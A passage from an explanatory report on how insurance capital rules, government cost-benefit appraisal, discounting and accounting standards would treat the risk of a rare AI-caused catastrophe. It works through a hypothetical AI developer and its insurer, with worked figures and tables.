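Suppose Crane's actuary reviews the estimate and decides that the yearly chance of an attack is 0.5% instead of 1%. There is now a 99.5% chance of no attack, so the 1-in-200 loss is zero:

| Amount for the Brant policy | 1% a year | 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Risk margin at 6% | $30 million | $0 |
| Capital requirement | About $500 million | $0 |

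The best estimate halves, as it should. The capital requirement falls to zero, and so does the risk margin, which is a percentage of it. A real insurer would still need some capital to cover its other risks and meet a legal minimum, but the Brant policy would add nothing to that amount, even though Crane could still owe $500 million.

Brant's four years without an attack can't show which estimate is right. The lower one would save Crane's shareholders about $40 million a year in capital costs, so the actuary who chooses may come under pressure to pick it.

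The harm to society shows the same threshold:

| Yearly chance of an attack | 1-in-200 loss | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $15.4 billion |
| 0.51% | $1 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 0.5% | $0 | $8.2 billion |
| 0.25% | $0 | $4.1 billion |

When the probability of an attack falls from 0.51% to 0.5%, the 1-in-200 loss drops by $1 billion, but the tail average (the average loss across the worst 0.5% of outcomes) barely changes. At 0.5%, those outcomes are exactly the attacks, so the tail average is the average cost of an attack, $8.2 billion.

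The threshold can also discourage insurers from combining policies. If two independent policies each have a $500 million limit and a 0.4% chance of a claim, either one alone has a 1-in-200 loss of zero. An insurer that sells both has a 0.8% chance of at least one claim, so its 1-in-200 loss is $500 million. Two insurers could each sell one policy and report no need for capital, although splitting the policies doesn't make a claim any less likely.

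Some regulators use a tail average instead. Switzerland, for example, sets capital by the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Applied to the harm to society, that measure would be $8.2 billion at a yearly chance of 1% and $4.1 billion at 0.5%, so halving the frequency halves the result. A tail average still depends heavily on the least certain losses. Policy limits reduce that problem for an insurer, so a tail average would be the better rule for Crane.

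### The US system

US states regulate insurers separately but coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Insurers report to state regulators under statutory accounting, which is designed to show whether an insurer can pay its claims and gives less weight to measuring profit than ordinary accounting does. Insurers count commissions as a cost immediately, and they don't reduce most claim reserves for the interest they will earn before paying the claims, which makes those reserves larger.

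Under American rules, an insurer earns each premium gradually over the policy's life and treats the unearned part as a liability. Crane would show the full $50 million on the first day and $25 million after six months. The first-day figure is higher than under EU rules because it is based on the premium Crane charged, not because regulators think the attack is more likely. If Crane had charged only $3 million, the first-day liability would be $3 million, less than the expected claim, unless Crane added a separate reserve for the shortfall.

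Regulators then compare the insurer's capital with a formula called risk-based capital. One part of it is a catastrophe charge. In March 2026, regulators added wildfire to the two catastrophes it already covered, according to the NAIC's *Property and Casualty Risk-Based Capital Newsletter* (2026):

Catastrophe charge = √(earthquake² + hurricane² + wildfire²)

Each entry is the modeled loss in the worst year in 100, after reinsurance. The square root reflects the assumption that the three perils are independent and so unlikely to strike in the same year. If an insurer's modeled losses are $300 million for earthquakes, $400 million for hurricanes and $120 million for wildfires, the charge is $514 million, only $14 million more than without wildfires.

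An AI catastrophe would not appear in this charge. It might slightly affect the charge for underwriting risk, which starts from industry averages. For the "other liability" line, where Crane's policy would probably belong, the 2026 average loss and expense ratio is 67.5%. But those averages come from past results, which include no AI catastrophe.

Regulators have also just raised the maximum discount that an insurer can get for spreading its business over several lines, from 30% to 45% for premiums and 65% for reserves, because actuaries found that current data support the new limits better. Those limits may well be right for the losses in the data. But the discount relies on the lines having separate losses, and an attack that triggered cyber, professional and general liability policies would cause losses in several lines at once.

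### What adding an AI catastrophe charge would take

Regulators can take years to add a peril. They first reviewed wildfire models in 2021 and 2022. According to the NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2025), four modeling companies later ran their models on the same set of properties, and regulators gained confidence because the results had become more consistent. Consistency is weaker evidence than accuracy, as the German and American reactor studies showed. But regulators at least had four working wildfire models to compare, whereas the AI event types CyberCube has published don't yet come with probabilities or losses.

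Severe convective storms, which bring hail and tornadoes, will probably be the next addition to the capital charge. Insurers already report their modeled losses from these storms for information only. Minutes from the NAIC (2026) show that regulators agreed in 2026 to include the storms in the charge and asked for a proposal for 2027 reporting. Draft instructions from the NAIC (2026) add them to the list. Reporting for information only would be a sensible first step for AI too. Regulators would get data on insurers' exposure without having to trust the estimates enough to base capital requirements on them.

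The worst year in 100 would be an awkward measure for the Brant attack. If the attack had a 1% chance each year, a model that simulated 10,000 years would include it in about 100. The charge depends on the hundredth-worst year, so random variation in the simulation could determine whether Crane had to hold $500 million or nothing. If the chance were clearly below 1%, the charge would be zero, whereas under Solvency II it stays at $500 million until the chance falls to 0.5%.

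Reinsurance could be another weak point. The formula adds 1.8% of most payments an insurer expects from reinsurers, in case they fail to pay. An insurer with a $500 million loss of which reinsurers owe $400 million would need $100 million for its own share plus $7.2 million for the reinsurers' share, or $107.2 million in total. That may be enough for a hurricane in one state, but reinsurers would be more likely to fail after an AI catastrophe that hit many of their clients at once.

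### Saving up for a catastrophe

Under any of these systems, Crane will report a $45 million profit from the Brant policy in a year without an attack and a $455 million loss in a year with one. An obvious way to even out these results is to put money aside in years without an attack.

International accounting standards don't allow Crane to call those savings a liability. An insurer can set up a reserve only for contracts it already has, and an attack in 2035 would fall on a policy that Crane hasn't sold yet, so Crane doesn't owe anyone money for it today. An earlier standard, IFRS 4, banned catastrophe reserves by name. Its replacement, IFRS 17, has applied since 2023 and leads to the same result, because insurers can count only the payments they expect under existing contracts. (A similar principle governs what Brant can put in its own accounts.)

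The main argument for the ban is that such reserves mislead investors. Managers could add to them in good years and draw on them in bad ones, so profits would look steady even when the business was not. The insurer can still keep the money if it reports it as capital. The argument against the ban is that shareholders can take capital out. After ten years without an attack, Crane might have paid out most of its $450 million profit as dividends, and some of the profit would have gone to tax.

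By contrast, section 341h of the German Commercial Code requires insurers to build up a reserve for risks so large that premiums and claims balance only over a period nobody can determine in advance. The detailed regulation names liability for pharmaceutical products, nuclear plants and terrorism, which have produced few claims but could produce enormous ones. It does not name AI, though the Brant attack would fit the Code's description well.

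German insurers show these reserves as a liability in their national accounts. Those that also publish accounts under international standards have to remove the liability there, so the money counts as equity, and Solvency II also treats it as capital.

The US also makes an exception for mortgage insurers, whose losses come mostly in housing crashes. They must put half of each premium into a contingency reserve and normally keep it there for ten years. If Crane had to save the entire $45 million a year, it would have the full $500 million after a little more than 11 years, with about a 90% chance of getting through the first 11 without an attack. Until then, it would still need outside capital, and its shareholders would get no dividends from the policy. If Crane saved only the expected payout of $5 million a year, it would take 100 years to reach $500 million.

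### Own-risk assessments

For now, the most natural place to report the risk of an AI catastrophe is the own risk and solvency assessment, or ORSA. An insurer uses it to tell its regulator how much capital it thinks it needs, including for risks that the standard formula leaves out. Solvency II requires an ORSA from every insurer it covers, and US states require a version from larger insurers.

Alder would meet the requirement by holding only enough capital to cover its 1-in-200 loss of $500 million. But there is a 0.2% chance that every policyholder claims the full limit, which would leave $1.5 billion of claims unpaid, or $2.1 billion if Alder also had to pay on the 600 professional liability policies. Alder's ORSA could report this and explain whether Alder will lower its limits, buy reinsurance or accept the risk. EU regulators can require more capital if the formula badly misstates an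 insurer's risk.

An ORSA's weakness is that the insurer chooses what goes into it. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't prove that the underwriters are wrong. But an underwriter who thinks policyholders manage AI risk adequately is unlikely to ask for the ORSA to include a chapter on it.

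### Stress tests

Regulators can avoid this problem with a stress test, in which they choose one event and ask many insurers what each would lose, much as Lloyd's does with its compulsory scenarios. They don't need to estimate the event's probability, so the 0.5% threshold doesn't apply. They can also see whether several insurers are relying on the same reinsurer.

The PRA included cyberattacks in its 2022 stress test of general insurers. It planned a "dynamic" test for May 2026, in which insurers would learn of a series of disasters one at a time and have to respond as they went. That format would suit an attack like Brant's, whose cost depends heavily on how long the victims take to contain it. There has not yet been a comparable exercise for AI, and Trout and colleagues recommend that the PRA, Lloyd's and the US Federal Insurance Office commission or prompt AI catastrophe scenarios.

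A stress test's accuracy depends on how well insurers know what their own policies cover. The PRA's *PS3/24* (2024) describes a new reporting form for cyber underwriting, which should help regulators add up cyber exposure across the market. The form could still miss AI losses that fall under professional or general liability policies. Trout and colleagues suggest that the PRA and Lloyd's also set a date by which insurers must end silent AI cover, and that the NAIC and Lloyd's collect data on the number of policies that cover AI, their premiums and their loss ratios.

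Regulators would also have to decide how severe to make the scenario. Alder would easily pass a test based on a limited failure costing $200 million, but it would fail if every policy paid its full limit, and so might most insurers with many customers on one model. Regulators would learn more by testing several sizes of the same attack, because they could see how large it has to be before insurers start to run out of money.

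## Economic appraisal and why it gives a different figure

Crane's regulator needs to know whether Crane could pay $500 million after an attack. A government deciding whether to make Brant add a safeguard needs to know whether the safeguard would prevent more harm than it costs. An economic appraisal compares the safeguard's expected costs and benefits, usually for society as a whole.

### How governments compare costs and benefits

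British departments follow the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026). They list the options, including carrying on as before, and estimate each one's costs and benefits to the whole country, in pounds where possible. They then convert future amounts into today's value and subtract the costs from the benefits. For a regulation, they normally look ten years ahead. US agencies do a similar analysis under Circular A-4, issued by the White House budget office. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to drop a 2023 revision and bring back the 2003 version.

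An appraisal counts harm no matter who pays for it. If Brant compensates a victim, the payment is a transfer that leaves society's total loss unchanged, because Brant loses what the victim gains. Insurance claims are transfers too. Crane's estimate of $82 million a year for society therefore includes losses that no insurer covers and that Brant could never pay for.

The UK government tells departments to count only effects on UK residents, with a few exceptions such as foreign aid. If a tenth of the harm from a Brant attack fell on the UK, a British appraisal would include only $8.2 million of the $82 million. Several countries could therefore each reject a safeguard that they would accept if they added their losses together.

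A more basic problem is that the Green Book defines a central estimate as the most likely value, and the most likely loss from a rare catastrophe such as the Brant attack is zero in any year. Even the 90th percentile is zero, because there is a 99% chance of no attack. On either measure, no safeguard against the attack would be worth buying. Departments may use an expected value instead, and for a rare catastrophe they have to. The UK government warns that confidence intervals and 90th percentiles often miss tail risks, and the 2003 US circular tells agencies to reflect the full range of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

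The UK government also tells departments not to count changes in GDP, because most proposals are too small to affect the whole economy. That reasoning is sensible for a road, but it fails for a policy meant to prevent a slump. The rule would leave out any wider slowdown after the worst attack, although including one would raise Crane's estimate almost 19-fold.

### Putting a value on lives

The value of a statistical life is what people would together pay to avoid one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $10 million in total and one fewer of them would die on average. US agencies use a value of about $10 million or more, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

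If the $100 billion version of the Brant attack killed 1,000 people, their deaths would account for $10 billion of the total. Courts use other methods, such as estimating what a victim would have earned, so the same deaths might add a quite different amount to Brant's own figure.

The $10 million comes from choices about small risks. Someone who would accept $100 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of death would not necessarily accept $10 million for certain death, so the value becomes less reliable as the risk grows.

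### Discounting

People generally prefer to have benefits sooner, so an appraisal gives less weight to harm avoided in the distant future. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* builds the main yearly rate like this:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

Here δ is impatience, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. L is an allowance for catastrophic and systemic risk. The UK government reasons that society should consume more now if a severe shock may be coming, so a higher L makes future benefits count for less. This makes sense for a new bridge, which an unrelated disaster might destroy, but little sense for a safeguard meant to prevent the disaster.

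Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, recommend cutting the main discount rate to 3%. They start from a risk-free rate of 2% and add 1 percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well. For what they call social insurance projects, such as pandemic preparedness, they would instead subtract 0.5 percentage points, giving 1.5%, because these projects help most when society is poorest and an extra pound matters most. All these rates fall for later years.

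This is what $1 billion of harm avoided in the future would count for today:

| When the harm would occur | February 2026 Green Book | Recommended standard rates | Recommended social insurance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $709 million | $744 million | $862 million |
| In 50 years | $197 million | $251 million | $524 million |
| In 100 years | $51 million | $78 million | $339 million |

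The Treasury has said it will cut the main discount rate to 3% and planned to publish the details with the budget on October 28, 2026, according to WDEZ. The 2003 US circular tells agencies to show results at both 3% and 7%. At 7%, $1 billion of harm in 50 years counts as $34 million today.

The discount rate matters most when a government pays now to prevent harm much later. It makes little difference for a safeguard that Brant pays for every year, because the cost and the benefit occur in the same year.

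### Risk aversion

A 1% chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $1 billion. Economists long defended using expected values for public projects with the Arrow-Lind theorem, which holds that a government can ignore a project's risk because it spreads that risk over so many people. A $100 billion loss, shared equally, would cost each American less than $300.

Freeman and Groom think recent evidence makes the theorem hard to support. It fits the Brant attack badly in any case, because the loss would not fall equally on everyone. In the worst version, 100,000 businesses would lose an average of $1 million each, and many would have no insurance for it. If owners would rather pay a bit more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, an appraisal can include that preference by giving extra weight to large losses for each victim. Crane's $82 million does not include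 this weight, so it is probably somewhat below what prevention is worth.

### Five figures for one attack

Crane's estimates of the attack have now produced five different amounts:

| Figure | Amount | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss to society | $82 million | How much harm does the attack cause in an average year? |
| Expected annual loss to Brant | $42 million | How much of that would Brant pay, if it owed everything but had only $20 billion? |
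| Premium before expenses | $45 million | What does Crane charge to pay the first $500 million? |
| 1-in-200 loss to society | $1 billion | What amount will the year's harm stay within, with 99.5% probability? |
| Tail average for society | $15.4 billion | How much harm occurs, on average, in the worst 0.5% of outcomes? |

Brant's $42 million assumes that a court holds it liable for all the harm. The three versions of the attack would then cost it $1 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion. Weighted by their probabilities, the costs come to $0.7 billion + $2.5 billion + $1 billion = $4.2 billion per attack, and 1% of that is $42 million. The other $40 million of society's expected loss comes from the $80 billion that Brant could not pay after the worst attack.

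The $45 million premium is close to Brant's $42 million expected loss only by coincidence. Crane's policy covers at most $500 million of the $20 billion and reduces Brant's expected loss by $5 million, leaving it with the other $37 million. The remaining $40 million of the premium pays for keeping capital available.

The five amounts measure different things, so none is a more cautious version of another. A government that compared a safeguard's cost with the $15.4 billion tail average would approve almost any proposal, because it would be treating a very bad outcome as if it happened every year.

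### A safeguard that society wants and Brant does not

Suppose Brant could add a safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of an attack, from 1% to 0.5%:

| Whose decision | Loss or premium before | After | Yearly saving | Saving minus the $30 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $82 million | $41 million | $41 million | $11 million |
| Brant | $42 million | $21 million | $21 million | −$9 million |
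| A manager who looks only at the premium | $45 million | $42.5 million | $2.5 million | −$27.5 million |

The safeguard passes the public test but not Brant's private one, with or without insurance. Under Crane's policy, the safeguard reduces Brant's uninsured loss by $18.5 million and its premium by $2.5 million, which gives the same $21 million total as before.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Such a company can take too little care because it can't lose more than it has, and Trout lists this first among the distortions that can have that effect. If Brant had $100 billion, its saving would be the full $41 million and it would buy the safeguard. If the courts made it pay for only 30% of the harm, its saving would fall to about $10 million. These figures leave out the customers Brant might lose after an attack, which would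 give it another reason to spend.

A government could require the safeguard or pay Brant slightly more than $9 million a year to add it. Either way, other people would gain $20 million a year.

The public test is not a comfortable pass, however. The UK government asks departments to find switching values, the points at which an option stops being worth its cost. Changing one assumption at a time, the safeguard would fail if:

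- it cost more than $41 million a year
- it reduced the chance of an attack by less than about 37%
- the yearly chance of an attack were below 0.73% to begin with
- an average attack cost less than $6 billion

Crane's range for the yearly chance runs from 0.1% to 5%, so the true benefit could be anywhere from $4.1 million to $205 million. Departments also have to correct for optimism bias, planners' tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. If similar projects had cost 20% more and achieved 20% less than planned, the corrected costs would be $36 million and the benefits $32.8 million, so the safeguard would fail the appraisal.

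### The case for conservative estimates

With a range that wide, a government might prefer a conservative estimate, one on the cautious side of the best estimate. One argument for this is that underestimating the risk can cost more than overestimating it. If the true chance of an attack is 0.1% and the government requires the safeguard, it wastes about $26 million a year. If the true chance is 5% and the government does nothing, society gives up a net benefit of $175 million a year.

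That is a good reason to take the 5% seriously, but an expected value already includes it. With the weights Crane gave earlier to 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the average saving is still about $41 million, so the government would buy the safeguard without exaggerating the risk.

The argument from manipulation is stronger. Brant supplies much of the evidence and benefits from a low figure. Until Brant shows otherwise, a regulator could assume that its emergency shutdown always comes too late. That would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to 5% and give Brant a strong reason to run drills and publish the results. A conservative assumption works here because Brant can replace it with evidence, but it works less well where nobody has evidence, such as on the cost of the worst attack.

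The last argument is about solvency, since an insurer that underestimates its losses may be unable to pay policyholders' claims. A regulator can address that risk by requiring more capital, as it can with reserves, without changing the forecast.

### The Perils of Prudence

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986), the best-known attack on conservative estimates, examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks from chemicals. The agency's assessors made a cautious assumption at nearly every step: factories ran at full capacity, people spent their whole lives outdoors at the most polluted spot, and humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive animals tested. Senior officials usually saw only the final upper bound.

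Cautious assumptions compound when an estimate multiplies them together. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor doubles each one, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. Crane's estimate has five main factors: the number of serious attacks, three failure rates and the average cost. Doubling each of them would turn $82 million into $2.6 billion a year, although no single change would look outrageous. The safeguard would then appear to save $1.3 billion a year, and a government might pay hundreds of millions for something worth $41 million.

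In practice, assessors exaggerate some risks more than others, which can lead officials to rank them in the wrong order. If every estimate were 32 times too high, the ranking would still be correct. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, the first twice as dangerous as the second. If assessors overstate the first risk by a factor of two and the second by a factor of ten, the second looks two and a half times as dangerous as the first, and a regulator who bans the second may push people toward the first, which is more dangerous.

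Poorly understood risks are exaggerated the most, because there is more room to exaggerate them. This nearly affected the EPA's 1985 decision to cut the amount of lead in gasoline. The agency thought the cut might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart disease and strokes among middle-aged men. Critics objected that refiners would add more benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the benzene risk to the whole population by extrapolating from workers with more than 1,000 times the ordinary exposure. For lead, it counted only effects documented at or near real exposure levels, and its estimate of deaths left out women and nonwhite men. The lead rule survived partly because even the inflated benzene estimate was fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations.

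Nichols and Zeckhauser want officials to use expected values. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is about 2 in 100,000, roughly twice the most likely figure and a fifth of the upper bound. If voters fear cancer more than other causes of death, officials can put a higher value on preventing it, but they should not change the probability.

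Caution about one danger can increase another. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about keeping a useful one off the market, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, a director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputed the belief in Congress that risk experts are overcautious. An estimate can be too low because it leaves out a cause of harm. Early reactor models, for example, left out accidents at several reactors at once. Critics of cautious estimates should therefore not assume that an estimate without deliberate margins is unbiased. Doubling the known factors would be a poor way to correct for the omission, since nobody knows whether the missing cause adds 10% to the risk or multiplies it by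 ten.

### Reporting the estimate and the margin separately

The usual compromise is to report a central estimate and a margin separately, so that anyone who disagrees with the margin can remove it. Crane could report an expected annual loss to society of $82 million and add that the loss would be $328 million higher if the yearly chance of an attack were 5%. A department could use the $82 million to compare safeguards, and a regulator worried about solvency could use both figures.

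I expect most disputes about conservatism would shrink if everyone reported this way, but some would remain. Brant could still hide optimism in the central estimate, where it is harder to spot than in a margin. A busy official may read only one of the figures. Someone also has to choose the size of the margin, which is hard when the 5% at the top of Crane's range has no confidence level.

Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that if scientists give officials a huge range and no probabilities, the officials have to make scientific judgments themselves. They therefore want scientists to say how likely each estimate is to be right, though they admit that for some questions those probabilities can come only from expert opinion.

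The compromise also assumes that a central estimate exists. For some catastrophes, the expected loss may have no finite value.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called a dismal theorem, in a paper on climate change. It says that under certain conditions society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to protect itself against a catastrophe, however unlikely. The argument goes like this:

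1. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor. If C is future consumption as a share of today's, economists often set the value of an extra dollar at C^(−μ), with the same μ as in the discount rate. If μ is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much when consumption has halved.

2. Nobody knows future consumption. Suppose first that its logarithm has a normal distribution with a known mean m and a known standard deviation σ. The expected value of an extra future dollar is then e^(−μm + μ²σ²/2), which is finite. Very bad outcomes make a dollar extremely valuable, but their probability falls even faster.

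3. In reality, people have to estimate σ from limited data. They must allow for the chance that the world is much more variable than it has looked so far. Averaging over the possible values of σ, under standard assumptions, gives a Student's t-distribution, which has much heavier tails than a normal one.

4. In those tails, the probability of a collapse shrinks more slowly than the value of a dollar grows. The expected value of an extra dollar is therefore infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes it thin enough.

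A simple example shows the last step. Take Jones's figure of $56,000 for yearly US consumption per person. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it halves once, and that the chance of k halvings is 1% divided by k³:

| Consumption falls to | Number of halvings | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $28,000 | 1 | 1% | 4 | 0.04 |
| $1,750 | 5 | 0.008% | 1,024 | 0.08 |
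| $55 | 10 | 0.001% | About 1 million | 10.5 |
| $1.71 | 15 | 0.0003% | About 1 billion | 3,200 |

The last column keeps growing, so the total has no limit. Almost all of it comes from outcomes that are extremely unlikely.

### Nordhaus's reply and the effect of a bound

William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, because it requires a heavy enough tail and a dollar that becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. If each halving in the example were ten times less likely than the one before, the values in the last column would shrink at every step and add up to only about 0.07.

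Nordhaus also objected to the theorem's implications. A society that accepted it would spend almost everything it had to avoid a tiny chance of an asteroid impact, leaving nothing for the next such risk. People accept tiny risks to their own lives, for example when they cross the road to buy a newspaper. He added that a climate catastrophe would happen only if the science turned out badly and governments also failed to respond as they watched it develop over decades.

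The table supports his objection. Nobody can live on $55 a year, let alone $1.71, so the rows that add most to the total describe a world in which everyone is already dead. An appraisal should stop at some worst outcome and give it a finite value.

A lower bound on consumption makes the answer finite, but the choice of bound then largely determines it. If consumption in the example can't fall below $1,750, the last column adds up to about 0.2, including the rows not shown. If it can fall to $55, the total is about 16, almost 80 times as much. Weitzman accepted that a bound removes the infinity, but argued that the result remains very sensitive to it. I think Nordhaus is right that nobody should act on an infinite figure, and Weitzman is right that a finite one may mostly reflect the bound somebody chose.

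Crane's contract sets a bound on its loss, but a government has to choose one for society, and it can use the value of a statistical life to do so. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing all of them would be an expected loss of $3.4 billion a year. That figure is finite, so a government could compare it with other spending.

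### Jones's model of spending on existential risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the value of life to ask how much the United States should spend to keep AI from killing everyone. He begins by noting that if a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year of US GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death.

The model takes it as given that companies will develop advanced AI. A typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years, and spending before then lowers it:

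Remaining risk = R × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − q)^(sT)]

| Input | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| R | Chance of extinction with no spending on safety | 1% |
| f | Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% |
| q | Share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate | 50% |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 |
| s | Share of GDP spent on safety each year | The model solves for this |

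Jones gives no weight to future generations in the baseline and discounts the future by about 1% a year. The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is about 180 today. For a rough lower bound, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which gives spending of 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP a year.

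The full solution is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes about two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
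| A year of GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year of GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some weight on one future generation | 29.5% |

More effective spending first raises the best amount, because safety becomes a better purchase, and then lowers it, because society needs to buy less.

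Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third. Each run calculates the best spending for someone who knows all the inputs, whereas a government has to choose one amount without knowing them, so the average is not quite a recommendation.

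He offers some support for the size of his figures. The US gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, though he says there is little reason to think that amount was optimal. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so his 1% is fairly low. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* reaches a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, and argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention, without any special concern for the distant future.

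Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending matter most, but they are the inputs with the least evidence. The best level of spending would drop from 15.8% of GDP to nothing if either the risk were 0.1% instead of 1% or spending were one-fifth as effective.

That drop to zero depends on the baseline assumption that removing half of the removable risk takes a full year of GDP, around $30 trillion, with no cheap safeguards to buy first. If one safeguard cost $30 billion and removed a tenth of the removable risk, it would prevent 17,000 American deaths on average, worth $170 billion before discounting, even if the total risk were only 0.1%. It would easily pass a cost-benefit test, although the model's optimal spending at that level of risk is zero.

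## What companies put in their accounts and prospectuses

Crane estimates the expected annual loss from the attack at $82 million for society and $42 million for Brant. Brant's accounts would contain neither figure, because accounts show what a company owns and owes on a particular date, and before an attack Brant owes nobody anything for it. If Brant sells shares to the public, it also has to warn investors about what could go wrong, but the warning doesn't have to include figures.

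### Why a 1% risk leaves the accounts at zero

IAS 37 is the international accounting standard for uncertain obligations, and ASC 450 is its closest US equivalent. Under either one, an accountant works through roughly the same four questions:

1. Has something already happened that could oblige the company to pay?
2. Is it probable that the company will have to pay?
3. Can the company estimate the amount?
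4. If it can't record a liability, is the chance of paying more than remote?

A company records a liability if something has already happened that will probably require it to pay, and it can estimate the amount. If the event has happened but payment is not probable, or nobody can estimate the amount, the company has a contingent liability. This is a possible obligation that it describes in the notes to its accounts but does not record as a debt. If the chance of payment is remote, the company can usually leave the obligation out altogether.

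Brant stops at the first question because no attack has happened, so its liability is zero. This holds whether the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1%, 1%, 5% or even 90%, since the second question is about paying for something in the past. The US rules specifically bar companies from recording general business risks as liabilities, and being uninsured doesn't create a liability either. The same principle stops Crane from recording a reserve for attacks in future years.

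The risk appears most clearly in Brant's accounts as the $50 million premium it pays Crane, which Brant reports as an expense over the year. An equally dangerous developer without insurance would report $50 million more profit.

### What changes after an attack

Suppose Brant's financial year ends on December 31 and the attack comes on January 10, before Brant has published its accounts. The December balance sheet shows no liability, because Brant had no obligation on that date. Brant has to describe the attack in the notes, and also explain any threat to the company's survival.

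The answer to the first question has changed for the next set of accounts. Brant has to judge whether claims are likely and how they would end, even if no one has sued yet. IAS 37 defines "probable" as more likely than not, while ASC 450 defines it as likely to occur. Accountants often take the ASC 450 definition to mean a chance of roughly 70% or more, although the standard gives no percentage.

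They also differ on how to choose a figure from a range. Suppose Brant's lawyers think it would owe between $2 billion and $8 billion if it lost in court, and no amount in the range is more likely than any other. IAS 37 calls for the midpoint and ASC 450 for the minimum:

| Chance that Brant loses | Accounts under IAS 37 | Accounts under ASC 450 | Chance × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Disclose, record nothing | Disclose, record nothing | $1.5 billion |
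| 60% | Record $5 billion | Disclose, record nothing | $3 billion |
| 90% | Record $5 billion | Record $2 billion, disclose up to $6 billion more | $4.5 billion |

If Brant has a 60% chance of losing, the same lawsuit is a $5 billion liability in one set of accounts and a note in the other. Under IAS 37, a rise in that chance from 49% to 51% would add $5 billion to Brant's liabilities, much as a small change in the probability of an attack could add $500 million to Crane's capital requirement.

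IAS 37 does use a probability-weighted average for large groups of similar obligations, such as product warranties. If 25,000 businesses each claimed $400,000 and Brant expected 40% of them to win, it would record 25,000 × 40% × $400,000 = $4 billion, even though each claim would probably fail. This works if the claims succeed or fail independently. If a single court ruling would decide all of them, Brant would owe either nothing or $10 billion, and $4 billion would be a poor estimate of either.

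Under IAS 37, Brant must also record Crane's $500 million as a separate asset instead of subtracting it from what it owes, and it can record that asset only once payment is virtually certain. If Crane disputed the claim, as insurers did after NotPetya, Brant might have to show the whole liability and no insurance asset.

AI developers already have obligations from past events. SpaceX acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026. As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses, according to a reposted press report, *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Some of those losses could come from complaints about sexualized images made by xAI's chatbot, Grok. The $530 million is an estimate of what SpaceX might pay for past events, so it does not measure the risk of a future catastrophe.

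A company can also have to account for a lawsuit over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic has to assess the lawsuit because it already exists, but it would assess what the court might order, which could be far less than the catastrophe would cost.

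### What US securities law asks for

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which investors read before they buy. It must include what the form requires and any other material information investors need to avoid being misled.

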